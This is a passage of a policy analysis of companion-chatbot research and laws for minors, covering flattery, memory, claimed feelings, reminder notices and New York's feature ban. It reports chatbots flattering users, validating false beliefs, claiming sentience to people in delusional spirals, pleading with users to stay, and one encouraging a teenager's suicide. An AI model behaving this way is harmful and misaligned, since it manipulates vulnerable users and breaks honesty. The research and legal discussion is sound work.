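People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the flattering version than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. The flattering version did not reduce the time people spent with others, and emotional wellbeing did not differ between the two groups.

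This is good evidence that flattery increases adults' reliance on a chatbot for advice, though the increase is small and falls well short of emotional dependence. The finding of lower social satisfaction is more tentative, because the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing the chatbot with their friends. Those who used the flattering version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, even though it remembered nothing between sessions.

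Letting users turn flattery off would probably not solve the problem. When 500 adults tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. These participants were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Warmth and flattery also tend to occur together in the models, as Kirk and colleagues found when they steered theirs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to reply more warmly, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warmer models were about 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The warmth training in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less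 reliable* (2025) combined empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, so it is unclear which of these made the models too agreeable. Warmth and flattery can be separated, since Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues varied flattery while keeping their instructions on tone the same. But a company that makes its chatbot kinder should check whether it has also become less honest.

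None of these experiments included teenagers, and some teenagers seem to dislike flattery. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school students described chatbots as "excessively compliant", and one said that conflict was a crucial part of emotional experience. Many avoided emotional conversations with AI and used it for schoolwork. These interviews can't show how common that attitude is, but they are a reason not to assume that all teenagers want chatbots to agree with them.

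### Would colder chatbots stop teenagers seeking help?

Critics of feature bans object that a distressed teenager may confide only in a chatbot that sounds as if it cares, and might tell nobody if lawmakers make chatbots colder. The objection depends on the assumptions that warmth gets teenagers to open up, that opening up helps them, and that they are then more likely to turn to a person who can do more for them than a chatbot.

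The first assumption is plausible. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, and they might be the first to stop using an emotionally distant chatbot. The effect may be modest, though, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth made adults only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts.

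Stanford Social Innovation Review reports on experiments by De Freitas and others in which AI companions reduced momentary loneliness, at least over a day and a week. These experiments are more direct evidence for the benefit of having access to a companion than for the benefit of any particular phrase it uses.

The evidence on turning to other people is weaker, and some of it points the other way. In another experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 592 adults discussed a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone they trusted. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations), and they expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. A teenager who reacted the same way might feel better and never mention the problem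 to her mother.

But that experiment varied flattery, so it does not show that sympathy discourages people from seeking help. Petrova (2026), in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, describes research on empathy that seems to show this effect. In the first of two experiments, 167 college students imagined being lonely and talking to a chatbot with either more or less empathy. Those who imagined the more empathetic one expected to feel better but less connected to other people. The students were only predicting how they would feel, so the headline is much too strong.

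Kim and colleagues' transcripts don't resolve this question either. In both chats, the student decides to speak to her classmates, but the researchers used a language model to write her lines. No experiment described here measured whether a sympathetic chatbot makes a real teenager more likely to talk to a parent or a counsellor.

The objection is therefore a good reason to allow kindness, but a poor defence of the other behaviours. A chatbot can take a child's distress seriously and suggest someone to call without promising to be there "no matter what happens" or begging her to stay. Flattery is the hardest to defend, because the warmer models in Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's study were less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. If a girl writes that everyone would be better off without her, the chatbot should respond gently to her feelings and tell her plainly that she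 is wrong.

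## Memory of earlier conversations

A chatbot that asks how yesterday's exam went can seem like a friend who has been wondering about it. From January 2027, New York's law bars a chatbot from using what a minor has told it about her health or personal life once twelve hours have passed or a new session has begun. Yet in two randomised trials, adults became about as attached to a chatbot without memory as to one with it. But people who already have a bond with a chatbot often describe its forgetting as a loss.

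### How a chatbot remembers

A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next. The software around it simulates memory by giving it earlier text to read before each reply. Within a conversation, the software resends everything so far, until the text is too long for the model to take in. For later conversations, it can save short notes ("has a sister called Maya, hates maths") and add them to each new chat. It can also search old chats for passages related to the latest message and insert those. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes MemoryBank, a companion system that retrieves past exchanges, builds a picture of the user, and adjusts what it keeps according to each memory's age and importance.

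A chatbot can remember both a preference ("answer in Spanish") and a personal disclosure ("my parents are separating and I can't sleep"). Remembering a preference mostly saves the user typing, but remembering a disclosure can comfort or hurt, depending on when it comes up. Guo and colleagues interviewed eight users about what their AI companions had remembered or forgotten. One was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another complained that a companion kept returning to a painful experience even when the user tried to change the subject. The researchers conclude that letting a chatbot keep a fact is different from letting it use that fact in a particular conversation, or mention it.

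It isn't always obvious which facts a user has shared in confidence. "No dairy" might reflect taste, an allergy or an eating disorder.

### Two trials of memory

Half the participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had a chatbot with memory. Another language model summarised each conversation, noting facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, and any advice the chatbot had given. From the second day, the researchers added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions. The other half had a chatbot that had no memory of earlier conversations.

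Participants noticed the difference, rating how far the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health, and it mostly had no detectable effect on attachment. It did slightly change what they thought the chatbot was.

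| What the researchers varied | Chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | AI assistants seem conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Memory or no memory | +2.98 | +4.53 |
| Emotional topics or policy debates | +5.72 | +5.42 |
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding | +14.48 | +11.01 |

Memory moved people towards seeing the chatbot as a friend about a fifth as much as relationship-seeking did. The trial is unlikely to have missed a large effect of memory on attachment. The comparison of topics, which also split participants in half, had a margin of error of about 2.3 points for both reliance and feeling understood, so the trial would probably have detected an effect of memory of four points or more on those measures.

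Warm chatbots also seemed to remember more than they did. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding one. A line such as "I was hoping you'd come back" suggests a shared past even though it contains no details from earlier conversations. A company could therefore remove a chatbot's memory and still leave users with some sense of being remembered.

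*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which memory was a main focus. For five days, 992 adults talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, profiles based on a questionnaire participants had completed for another, and neither for a third. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but the increase did not differ detectably between the groups. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

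Memory may have led people to reveal more, though. The researchers counted personal disclosures in the chat logs, and the count rose faster with memory than without it, by an extra 0.096 per session. Over the four sessions after the first, that adds up to:

0.096 × 4 ≈ 0.4 extra disclosures per conversation

The average without memory was about three. People with memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may have disclosed more without noticing. This result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

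The trial did not fully isolate the effect of memory. The chatbot with memory also had instructions on how to personalise its replies, and people were already less inclined to take its advice after the first session, when it had no earlier conversation to remember. By the end, they had also become less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, whereas the questionnaire group had not. Memory probably wasn't the main reason, because the group without any personalisation became less comfortable too, though Akbulut and colleagues suggest that remembering earlier conversations makes a chatbot more like a person and so an easier substitute for one.

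There is little other experimental evidence. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 people found conversations with robots more natural when the robots had long-term memory, but the paper reported no measure of attachment. *Not Forgotten* (2026) notes that robotics researchers have focused on how to build memory rather than on how people experience it.

### Why users mind being forgotten

Memory matters much more in users' own accounts. Namvarpour and colleagues studied Reddit posts apparently written by teenagers and developed the idea of *relational continuity*, the user's sense that past conversations remain part of an ongoing relationship. In their account, continuity adds a past to the present relationship that a chatbot's replies create. Users worked to maintain that past by keeping biographies, correcting forgotten details and copying old chats into new accounts, though one user's character kept forgetting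 despite repeated reminders.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 chatbot users in China, aged 18 to 35, for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*. Thirty-three similarly described distress when the chatbot was unavailable or lost its memory, and the researchers report that users experienced losing a shared history as "profound grief". But the interviewers also asked how it would feel if the AI's entire chat history were gone, so some users may have been describing how they expected to feel rather than a loss they had experienced. The researchers had also recruited people who were already emotionally involved with a chatbot.

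The trials and the accounts can both be right. The trials compared people whose chatbot had memory with people whose chatbot never had it, whereas the users in these accounts describe losing it. Memory could matter a lot to an existing bond while doing little to create one.

The trials may also have been too short for a shared past to develop. They lasted a month at most, with brief daily conversations, whereas one of Guo and colleagues' interviewees had been attached to the same character for six or seven years. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy, so they mostly gave their chatbot opinions to remember rather than private matters. Their main analysis did not test whether memory mattered more in emotional conversations.

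Good and bad recall could also cancel out in an average. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a companion agent, one participant, pleased that the agent remembered a new after-work café routine, called it "a very good change". But twelve participants reported that the agent forgot things, and six that it confused times or contexts.

The 13-point illusion suggests that some users may attribute to memory an effect that comes from warmth or familiarity. One Reddit user wanted a character's old wording, emojis and excited punctuation back, none of which requires the chatbot to remember anything about the user.

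So memory is probably a weak cause of new attachment for adults in the first few weeks. But a fourteen-year-old whose friends forget her birthday might care much more about being remembered than the average adult in these trials did.

### The twelve-hour limit

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids chatbots to use information about a minor's mental or physical health, wellbeing or "matters personal to the user" if the minor gave it more than twelve hours ago "or in any previous user session". The rule on previous sessions makes this much stricter than a twelve-hour limit alone, which would matter only in sessions longer than twelve hours. If a girl closes the app at four and starts a new session at five, the chatbot can't use anything personal she told it before four.

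The text doesn't define a session or a personal matter. Levy reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, considers several of the law's categories broadly worded or undefined. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a lobbying memo against an earlier version, calls the limit "arbitrary" and warns that it would impair account preferences and accessibility features. A company could probably still store a user's preferred language. But a boy who asks for short sentences because he has dyslexia has revealed something personal, and a cautious company might make him ask again every day.

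Supporters defend the limit mainly as a way to prevent attachment. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on the bill, lists "user data retention" among the ways chatbots simulate companionship. The New York State Senate says the bill would apply to many of the ways chatbots can "stimulate emotional connections with minors".

The limit could do some good. It would stop a chatbot from bringing up a lonely boy's heartbreak from the night before to get him talking again, and it would prevent the unwelcome reminders that Guo and colleagues' interviewees described. If memory encourages disclosure, the limit might also lead teenagers to confide a little less. But the adult trials give little reason to expect attachment to fall much.

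The most attached teenagers could also get around the rule by pasting a summary of old chats into a new one, so that the chatbot acquires the information again. Some of the Reddit users already copied their histories between accounts. The rule also gives a teenager who wants continuity a reason to keep one session open all evening.

The limit's worst effects could be on safety, for which the memory clause states no exception. Suppose a girl writes on Sunday night that she has been thinking about suicide, and on Monday starts a new chat to ask about the dose of a common painkiller. That question is usually harmless, and the chatbot would need Sunday's conversation to recognize that this time it might not be, but the law forbids it to use that conversation. Or suppose a boy in recovery from anorexia asks for a strict diet plan a week after mentioning his illness. The same law prohibits replies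 that facilitate disordered eating, yet it bars the chatbot from using what he said about his illness, which is what makes the diet plan dangerous.

Companies could reduce the danger by treating every minor as possibly at risk, for example by refusing to give any of them a severe diet. But they can't be that cautious with every question that is harmless when most teenagers ask it. Users could also repeat what they said in earlier conversations, but a girl who found it hard to mention suicide once may not mention it again. One participant in *PAIR* had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day, and that was probably much easier to repeat.

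None of these studies tested whether memory makes a chatbot respond better in a crisis. Users often complain that chatbots forget, so parents shouldn't rely on memory as a safeguard. Still, it is hard to defend a law that stops a chatbot from acting on a suicide risk recorded in an earlier conversation.

A better rule would distinguish between using what a user has confided and mentioning it. Guo and colleagues propose that a companion chatbot should choose whether to ignore a past detail, let it shape the reply silently, mention it, or ask first. Under such a rule, the chatbot could refuse the boy's diet plan and suggest a doctor without bringing up his anorexia. Replies written under their procedure won by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points when two language models judged them, but the researchers have not yet tested the procedure with users.

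### Privacy as a reason for limits

Privacy is a stronger reason than attachment to limit what chatbots do with the personal information users share. A leaked message about self-harm could hurt a teenager whether or not she was fond of the chatbot. People also confide in chatbots readily. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, adults rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68.2 out of 100 on average, far above their scores on the other measures of attachment.

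But the twelve-hour limit does little for privacy, because it restricts what a chatbot uses in conversation, not what the company stores. A company could obey it and still keep the girl's messages for years, where a hacker might find them. The same New York act does require companies to delete the information they collect to check a user's age as soon as the check is done, unless another law requires them to keep it.

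A privacy rule would set a date for deleting what teenagers confide to a chatbot and let them see, correct and erase it before then. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that users control what a chatbot remembers, partly because some users could not tell whether a company had deleted their chats, while others lost conversations they wanted to keep. Several people interviewed by Guo and colleagues also wanted to inspect and delete stored information, and one wanted the companion to ask each time before using it. Deletion would eventually remove records of suicide risk too, but a limit of several weeks would at least keep them through the days just after a teenager discloses the risk.

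## Claimed feelings and reminders that the chatbot is a machine

A chatbot that tells a grieving boy "I cried when my dog died too" implies that it is human, has feelings and has lived through something similar. If it adds that it hates to see him sad, it also claims to care about him. In 2025, New York and California both responded to companion chatbots by requiring reminders that the user is talking to a machine. But most chatbot users already know that, and many get attached anyway.

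### Telling people that their partner is an AI

Researchers can test the effect of believing that a partner is human by showing people the same replies and changing only the label. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did this with German university students aged 18 to 35. For 15 minutes, participants exchanged answers to personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was, with a partner whose answers were prepared in advance. Some of these came from real students and others from a language model playing fictional students. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, whether or not this was true.

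Participants who believed they had an AI partner felt less close to it afterwards (3.72 against 4.17, about a quarter of a standard deviation) and wrote shorter answers. But they had grown closer to it during the conversation, by 1.03 points, compared with 1.21 points for those who believed in a human. Subtracting the growth from the final ratings gives a rough idea of where each group began:

Told the partner was human: 4.17 − 1.21 = 2.96

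Told the partner was an AI: 3.72 − 1.03 = 2.69

More than half of the final gap therefore seems to have existed before the conversation started. People were cooler towards an AI at first, then warmed to it almost as much as they would have warmed to a person.

Participants felt closest to the language model when they took it for a human. Its answers to the personal questions then made them feel closer than the real students' answers did (4.48 against 3.85). A company could profit from such deception, which is a good reason to forbid it. However, the researchers excluded anyone with mental health difficulties, so the results may not apply to the people most likely to rely on a companion chatbot.

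Other experiments also find a modest penalty for the AI label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice. Those told that an AI wrote it gave it 3.08 for emotional empathy, against 3.41 from those told that a human did. But people can still value a chatbot's sympathy when they know its source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people choose repeatedly between caring responses from a human and an AI, accurately labelled. Two of the four studies used American undergraduates with an average age of 19. Participants chose the human more often, but they rated the AI's responses higher when they chose them, including on how well the responses made them feel heard.

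### Claims to feel, to care and to have a past

A chatbot's claims to have feelings, to care and to have a past are harder to test separately, because they often appear together in an ordinary sentence. Researchers usually vary *self-disclosure*, which is how much the chatbot reveals about itself and can include both emotions and experiences.

In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), people discussing films felt closer to a chatbot that shared emotions than to one that shared facts. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a three-week study in which a chatbot disclosed nothing, a little or a lot about itself. Its disclosures encouraged people to reveal more in return and increased their sense of intimacy. The review also describes an experiment on stress in which a chatbot helped more when it both disclosed something about itself and validated the user's feelings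 than when it did only one.

Deeper disclosure can also put people off. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 university students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a human. The counsellor disclosed either nothing about itself, some surface-level experiences, or deep emotions. Students felt most intimate with the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed surface-level experiences, and less so when it disclosed deep emotions. With the human-like counsellor, ratings generally rose as the disclosures deepened.

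This resembles the dose curve in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where attachment fell at the warmest setting, and suggests that the fall may depend on how a product looks. People may find professions of deep sorrow absurd in a plain text box but accept the same words from an app with a human face. A ban on claimed feelings could therefore matter more for companion apps with human avatars than for general-purpose chatbots.

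The evidence on lived experience is more limited. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, the language model's answers contained more self-disclosure than the real students' answers, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. The researchers think this explains the language model's advantage. But the analysis covers only 12 sets of answers, and all the participants in it believed their partner was human, so it doesn't show how people react to a past they know is invented.

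*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied several qualities of a chatbot's replies, including warmth, competence and empathy. Going from the least to the most warmth raised people's closeness to the chatbot by 0.76 points, while the same change in competence raised it by 0.41. Affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) raised closeness by 0.27 points, and cognitive empathy (understanding them) raised it by 0.24. A chatbot that only shows it has understood a problem may therefore bring people about as close as one that also seems to share their feelings.

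Like Telari and colleagues' results, this suggests that banning only claims of feelings might not reduce closeness much. Kim and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots appears to be the only experiment on these claims that included anyone under 18.

### Does AI seem conscious, or is it?

A chatbot can seem conscious to people who don't believe it is. Kirk and colleagues measured both the impression and the belief at the end of their four-week trial with UK adults. They asked how conscious AI assistants seem "when you interact with them". They also asked whether AI assistants really are conscious, have emotions, are aware of their own existence, feel pain or upset when insulted, and feel pleased when thanked. They averaged those five answers into a single measure of belief.

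| | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| AI seems conscious, after four weeks of conversations | +11.01 |
| AI is conscious, after four weeks of conversations | +4.93 |
| AI is conscious, a month after one conversation | +0.88 (not significant) |

Most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious, but a month with one chatbot made them less sure. This is striking because the questions were about AI assistants in general.

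Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change in belief requires repeated interactions, but the timing of the questions allows another explanation. People in the four-week trial answered right after their last conversation, whereas those who had only one conversation answered a month later. A single conversation might change beliefs for a few days, and the effect might fade before it is measured.

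These results don't show what claimed feelings do by themselves, because the relationship-seeking versions differed in several other ways. Even memory, which isn't a claim about feelings, made AI seem somewhat more conscious. Emotional language probably still contributes to that impression. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which people judged samples of a chatbot's conversation. The chatbot seemed more conscious when a sample contained more emotion and reflection on its own thinking, while displays of knowledge made it seem less conscious.

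The most worrying examples come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined the conversations of people whose chatbot use involved delusions. All of them misjudged the chatbot's sentience, and in all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or implied it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. These are correlations in an extreme group, so the claims may not have caused the delusions. But the correlations suggest that chatbots tend to make these claims when users are most inclined to believe them.

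### Should a law assume that chatbots feel nothing?

A rule against claimed feelings seems to assume that chatbots have none. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. But the paper leaves open whether people who think otherwise are irrational and whether anyone should try to correct them. Freire and colleagues, who worry a great deal about anthropomorphism, also accept that attributing a mental capacity to an AI is not necessarily a mistake.

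Lawmakers can mostly avoid this dispute. A law could forbid a chatbot to tell a child that it has feelings, because nobody has good evidence for the claim, without requiring it to say that it definitely doesn't. A California bill, SB 1119, takes roughly this approach. As the bill stood in July 2026, companies would have to prevent companion chatbots from claiming to children that they are "sentient, conscious, or human" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). It is less clear whether that wording would cover "I missed you", which implies a feeling without explicitly claiming sentience. New York's 2026 law deals with expressed emotion more directly.

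### What the reminder laws require

New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots covers users of all ages. It requires companies to remind users that they are not interacting with a human at least once a day, and again in conversations lasting more than three hours, as summarised in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025). The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026).

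California's SB 243 requires a company to give notice that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI. By default, it must also show the minor a notice at least every three hours in a continuing interaction that says to take a break and states that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

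California's three-hour interval between periodic notices is long for a teenager. A girl who chats for two hours before dinner and two hours after might never see one if the company treats the dinner break as the end of an interaction. A fourteen-year-old who told the app he is twenty might not get one either, because the duty depends on what the company knows about his age.

The notices also address only one of the four claims. They state that the chatbot isn't human, but not whether it has feelings or cares about the user. One person in the delusional-spirals study called the chat "a conversation between two sentient beings", and another told the chatbot that it was as self-aware as a human. Both could accept everything in California's notice and still hold these beliefs.

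### Do reminders make people less attached?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether periodic reminders make users less attached to a companion chatbot. The label experiments don't test this, because they compare people who think their partner is human with people who know it isn't. People who download a companion app normally know from the start that they are talking to a machine, so a reminder doesn't correct a false belief.

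A notice that a chatbot is an AI may add little. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked briefly to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card saying that the content was AI-generated, then a banner throughout the chat. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label afterwards, but it made no detectable difference to how warmly they felt towards the chatbot, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5.2 points out of 100. This is probably because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

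A third group saw both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and to hide that aim. Seeing the instructions cut the chatbot's effect on their opinions roughly in half, from 13.1 points to 6.3, and they rated the chatbot 5 points colder than people who saw only the label did.

Participants had only short conversations with a campaign's chatbot and hadn't spent months befriending it. Still, the result suggests a better kind of notice for companion apps. If a company has designed a character to keep people talking, telling a teenager about that design might affect her more than telling her the character is a machine, because she may not already know about it. The effect could wear off as she got used to the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same possibility about their own notice.

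Users' accounts also suggest that knowing a chatbot is artificial offers little protection. Namvarpour and colleagues found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress among the Reddit users whose posts they studied. One user, apparently a teenager, felt that a character had died when an update changed its personality. The user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school had no false belief for a reminder to correct. Chen and colleagues found that many of the young Chinese adults they studied recognised that the AI was artificial but described its care as emotionally genuine. So people can be attached to an AI that they know is artificial, though neither study can show how often this happens.

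### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University think reminders could make matters worse for some users (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't mock them or tell the whole school. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder could encourage the disclosures that lead to attachment.

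They also point out that some users are both comforted by a chatbot and sad that it isn't a person. A reminder that it is a machine might deepen that sadness in someone who already feels alone. They are most concerned that a user could come to see death as a way of joining the chatbot, and they cite a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

Part of this argument has some support. One Reddit user in the Drexel study found it easier to say things because no real person was there to judge them. But that doesn't mean a reminder increases this effect, since the user already knew that nobody was there. The single death is a reason to be careful about the wording and timing of reminders, but it doesn't show that a reminder contributed.

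The argument about distress is more convincing. A reminder can hurt without telling people anything new, as a letter addressed to a dead relative can. But if bringing a known fact to mind can hurt, it might also prompt a user to close the app and ring a friend. We don't know which reaction is more common, or whether this differs between a lonely 14-year-old and an adult passing the time. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

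In the meantime, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's suggestion that companies should sometimes pause reminders seems sensible. A notice that appears while a user is choosing a character probably does little damage. The same notice could be cruel during a conversation about self-harm, when the user needs a crisis line number much more than a reminder that the chatbot is a machine. If notices are triggered only by time, they could appear in either situation.

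### Correcting a belief without weakening a bond

Lawmakers may want reminders to correct false beliefs or to weaken attachment, and a measure that achieves one can fail at the other. Suppose a boy thinks a company employee is typing a character's replies. A clear notice could correct him within seconds, but he might remain just as fond of the character. Kleinert and colleagues' study suggests this can happen, since participants grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI.

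Users' belief that an AI is conscious and their attachment to it can move in opposite directions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the belief rose steadily with the chatbot's level of relationship-seeking, while attachment peaked at a moderate level. Toning down the most relationship-seeking chatbots might therefore weaken the belief but strengthen the attachment.

Correcting a false belief is worthwhile even if the user stays attached to the chatbot. A girl in crisis who thinks she has told a human counsellor about her plans may see no need to tell anyone else. Some confusion is subtler than this. One Reddit user sometimes couldn't tell whether they remembered something from ordinary life or from a chat, and a reminder that the chatbot is a machine would not sort out those memories.

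Honesty is therefore a better justification for these rules than attachment. It is also a reason to prevent chatbots from making false claims rather than add notices beside them. If a character insists that it is a real person crying at the keyboard, a 13-year-old who sees a banner identifying it as a chatbot still has to decide which to believe, and she has probably spent far more time with the character.

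## Laws that ban features

New York has gone beyond requiring reminders and banned the false claims. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, forbids chatbots from telling minors that they have feelings, acting as minors' friends, giving them opinions or flattering them. The law covers much of the behaviour that made adults more attached in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but its wording is so broad that companies can't easily tell what a chatbot may still say to an unhappy teenager. Washington and Oregon have narrower rules, and China tries to prevent dependence among users of all ages. The tests that might show whether a chatbot complies with these rules are still crude.

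### Whom New York's law covers

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people can type or talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law covers systems that aren't sold as companions, so general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT almost certainly count.

Exemptions cover customer service, "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and systems that businesses use internally. The first two apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. There is no separate exemption for education. A maths tutor that talks only about maths might count as technical assistance, but one that also asks about a pupil's weekend probably would not.

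The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the forbidden features only to users it has verified as adults. A 40-year-old who refuses the age check gets the same chatbot as a child. The law doesn't apply to users who are physically outside the state, so a child in New Jersey could get a different chatbot from a child in New York.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also make a company pay damages, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text doesn't define "violation". If each forbidden reply counted as one, 40 replies to one child could bring up to $1 million in penalties, but if each affected child counted as one, the maximum would be $25,000.

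The text sets 1 January 2027 as the start date, as do news reports by Levy, Yanes (*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026) and LaCasse (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June instead, and says the governor's approval memo might change the date. New York governors sometimes use these memos to record amendments that legislators have agreed to pass later. But a memo can't amend a statute by itself, so the January date stands unless the legislature changes it.

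### Humanlike behaviour and dangerous content

The law lists twelve categories of "unsafe" features, which have quite different justifications.

| Clause | What a chatbot may not do with a minor | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is human or alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | Humanlike behaviour |
| (b) | Imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure | Humanlike behaviour |
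| (c) | Give personal opinions or make emotional appeals | Humanlike behaviour |
| (d) | Flatter the user | Manipulation |
| (e) | Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Humanlike behaviour |
| (f) | Use personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Humanlike behaviour |
| (g) | Deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature" | Humanlike behaviour |
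| (h) | Use other features that the attorney general identifies as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | Humanlike behaviour |
| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Dangerous content |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | Manipulation |
| (k) | Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Manipulation |
| (l) | Produce sexually explicit material | Dangerous content |

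At the signing, according to LaCasse, Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him to end his life. The letter supports clause (i), the ban on promoting suicide, and that argument would apply equally to a chatbot with no personality. The case for the clauses on humanlike behaviour is less direct, because it depends on such behaviour causing attachment and attachment leading to harm. If a court struck down the clause on opinions, the ban on promoting suicide would remain in force.

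Clause (g) goes further than forbidding a chatbot to claim sentience, because it treats it as settled that chatbots have none.

Clause (a) could ban a lot of roleplay, because it covers fictional human characters and makes no exception for users who ask for them. On a plain reading, a chatbot couldn't play Juliet for a girl studying Shakespeare, or the crush a nervous boy wants to practise asking out. Some teenagers on Reddit said this kind of rehearsal really helped them.

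The law may not cover the most effective way of keeping people in a conversation. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the promise of "one more thing" kept adults in the conversation longest, while "Please don't leave, I need you!" did little to keep them there. Clause (c) clearly covers the plea as an emotional appeal, but it probably doesn't cover the promise. Clause (k) seems to apply only where the pursuit of engagement overrides a safety guardrail, so the promise might be legal.

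### A 15-year-old asks for comfort

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo tells a chatbot that she has failed a chemistry exam, feels awful and wants cheering up. The table applies the law's wording to seven possible replies. No court has interpreted the law yet, so these results are interpretations of its text.

| Possible reply | Relevant clause | Does the law appear to forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| "It breaks my heart that you're upset." | Emotion (a) | Yes |
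| "I'm your friend, and I'm on your side." | Relationship (b) | Yes |
| "I think your teacher set an unfair exam." | Opinion (c) | Yes |
| "You're far cleverer than that grade." | Flattery (d) | Probably |
| "You told me on Monday that your parents were fighting. Did that make it hard to study?" | Memory (f) | Yes, unless it is still the same session and under twelve hours later |
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | Emotion (a) | Unclear |
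| "Failing an exam is upsetting, but one grade rarely decides a course. Going over the questions you missed could help with the next one." | None | Probably not |

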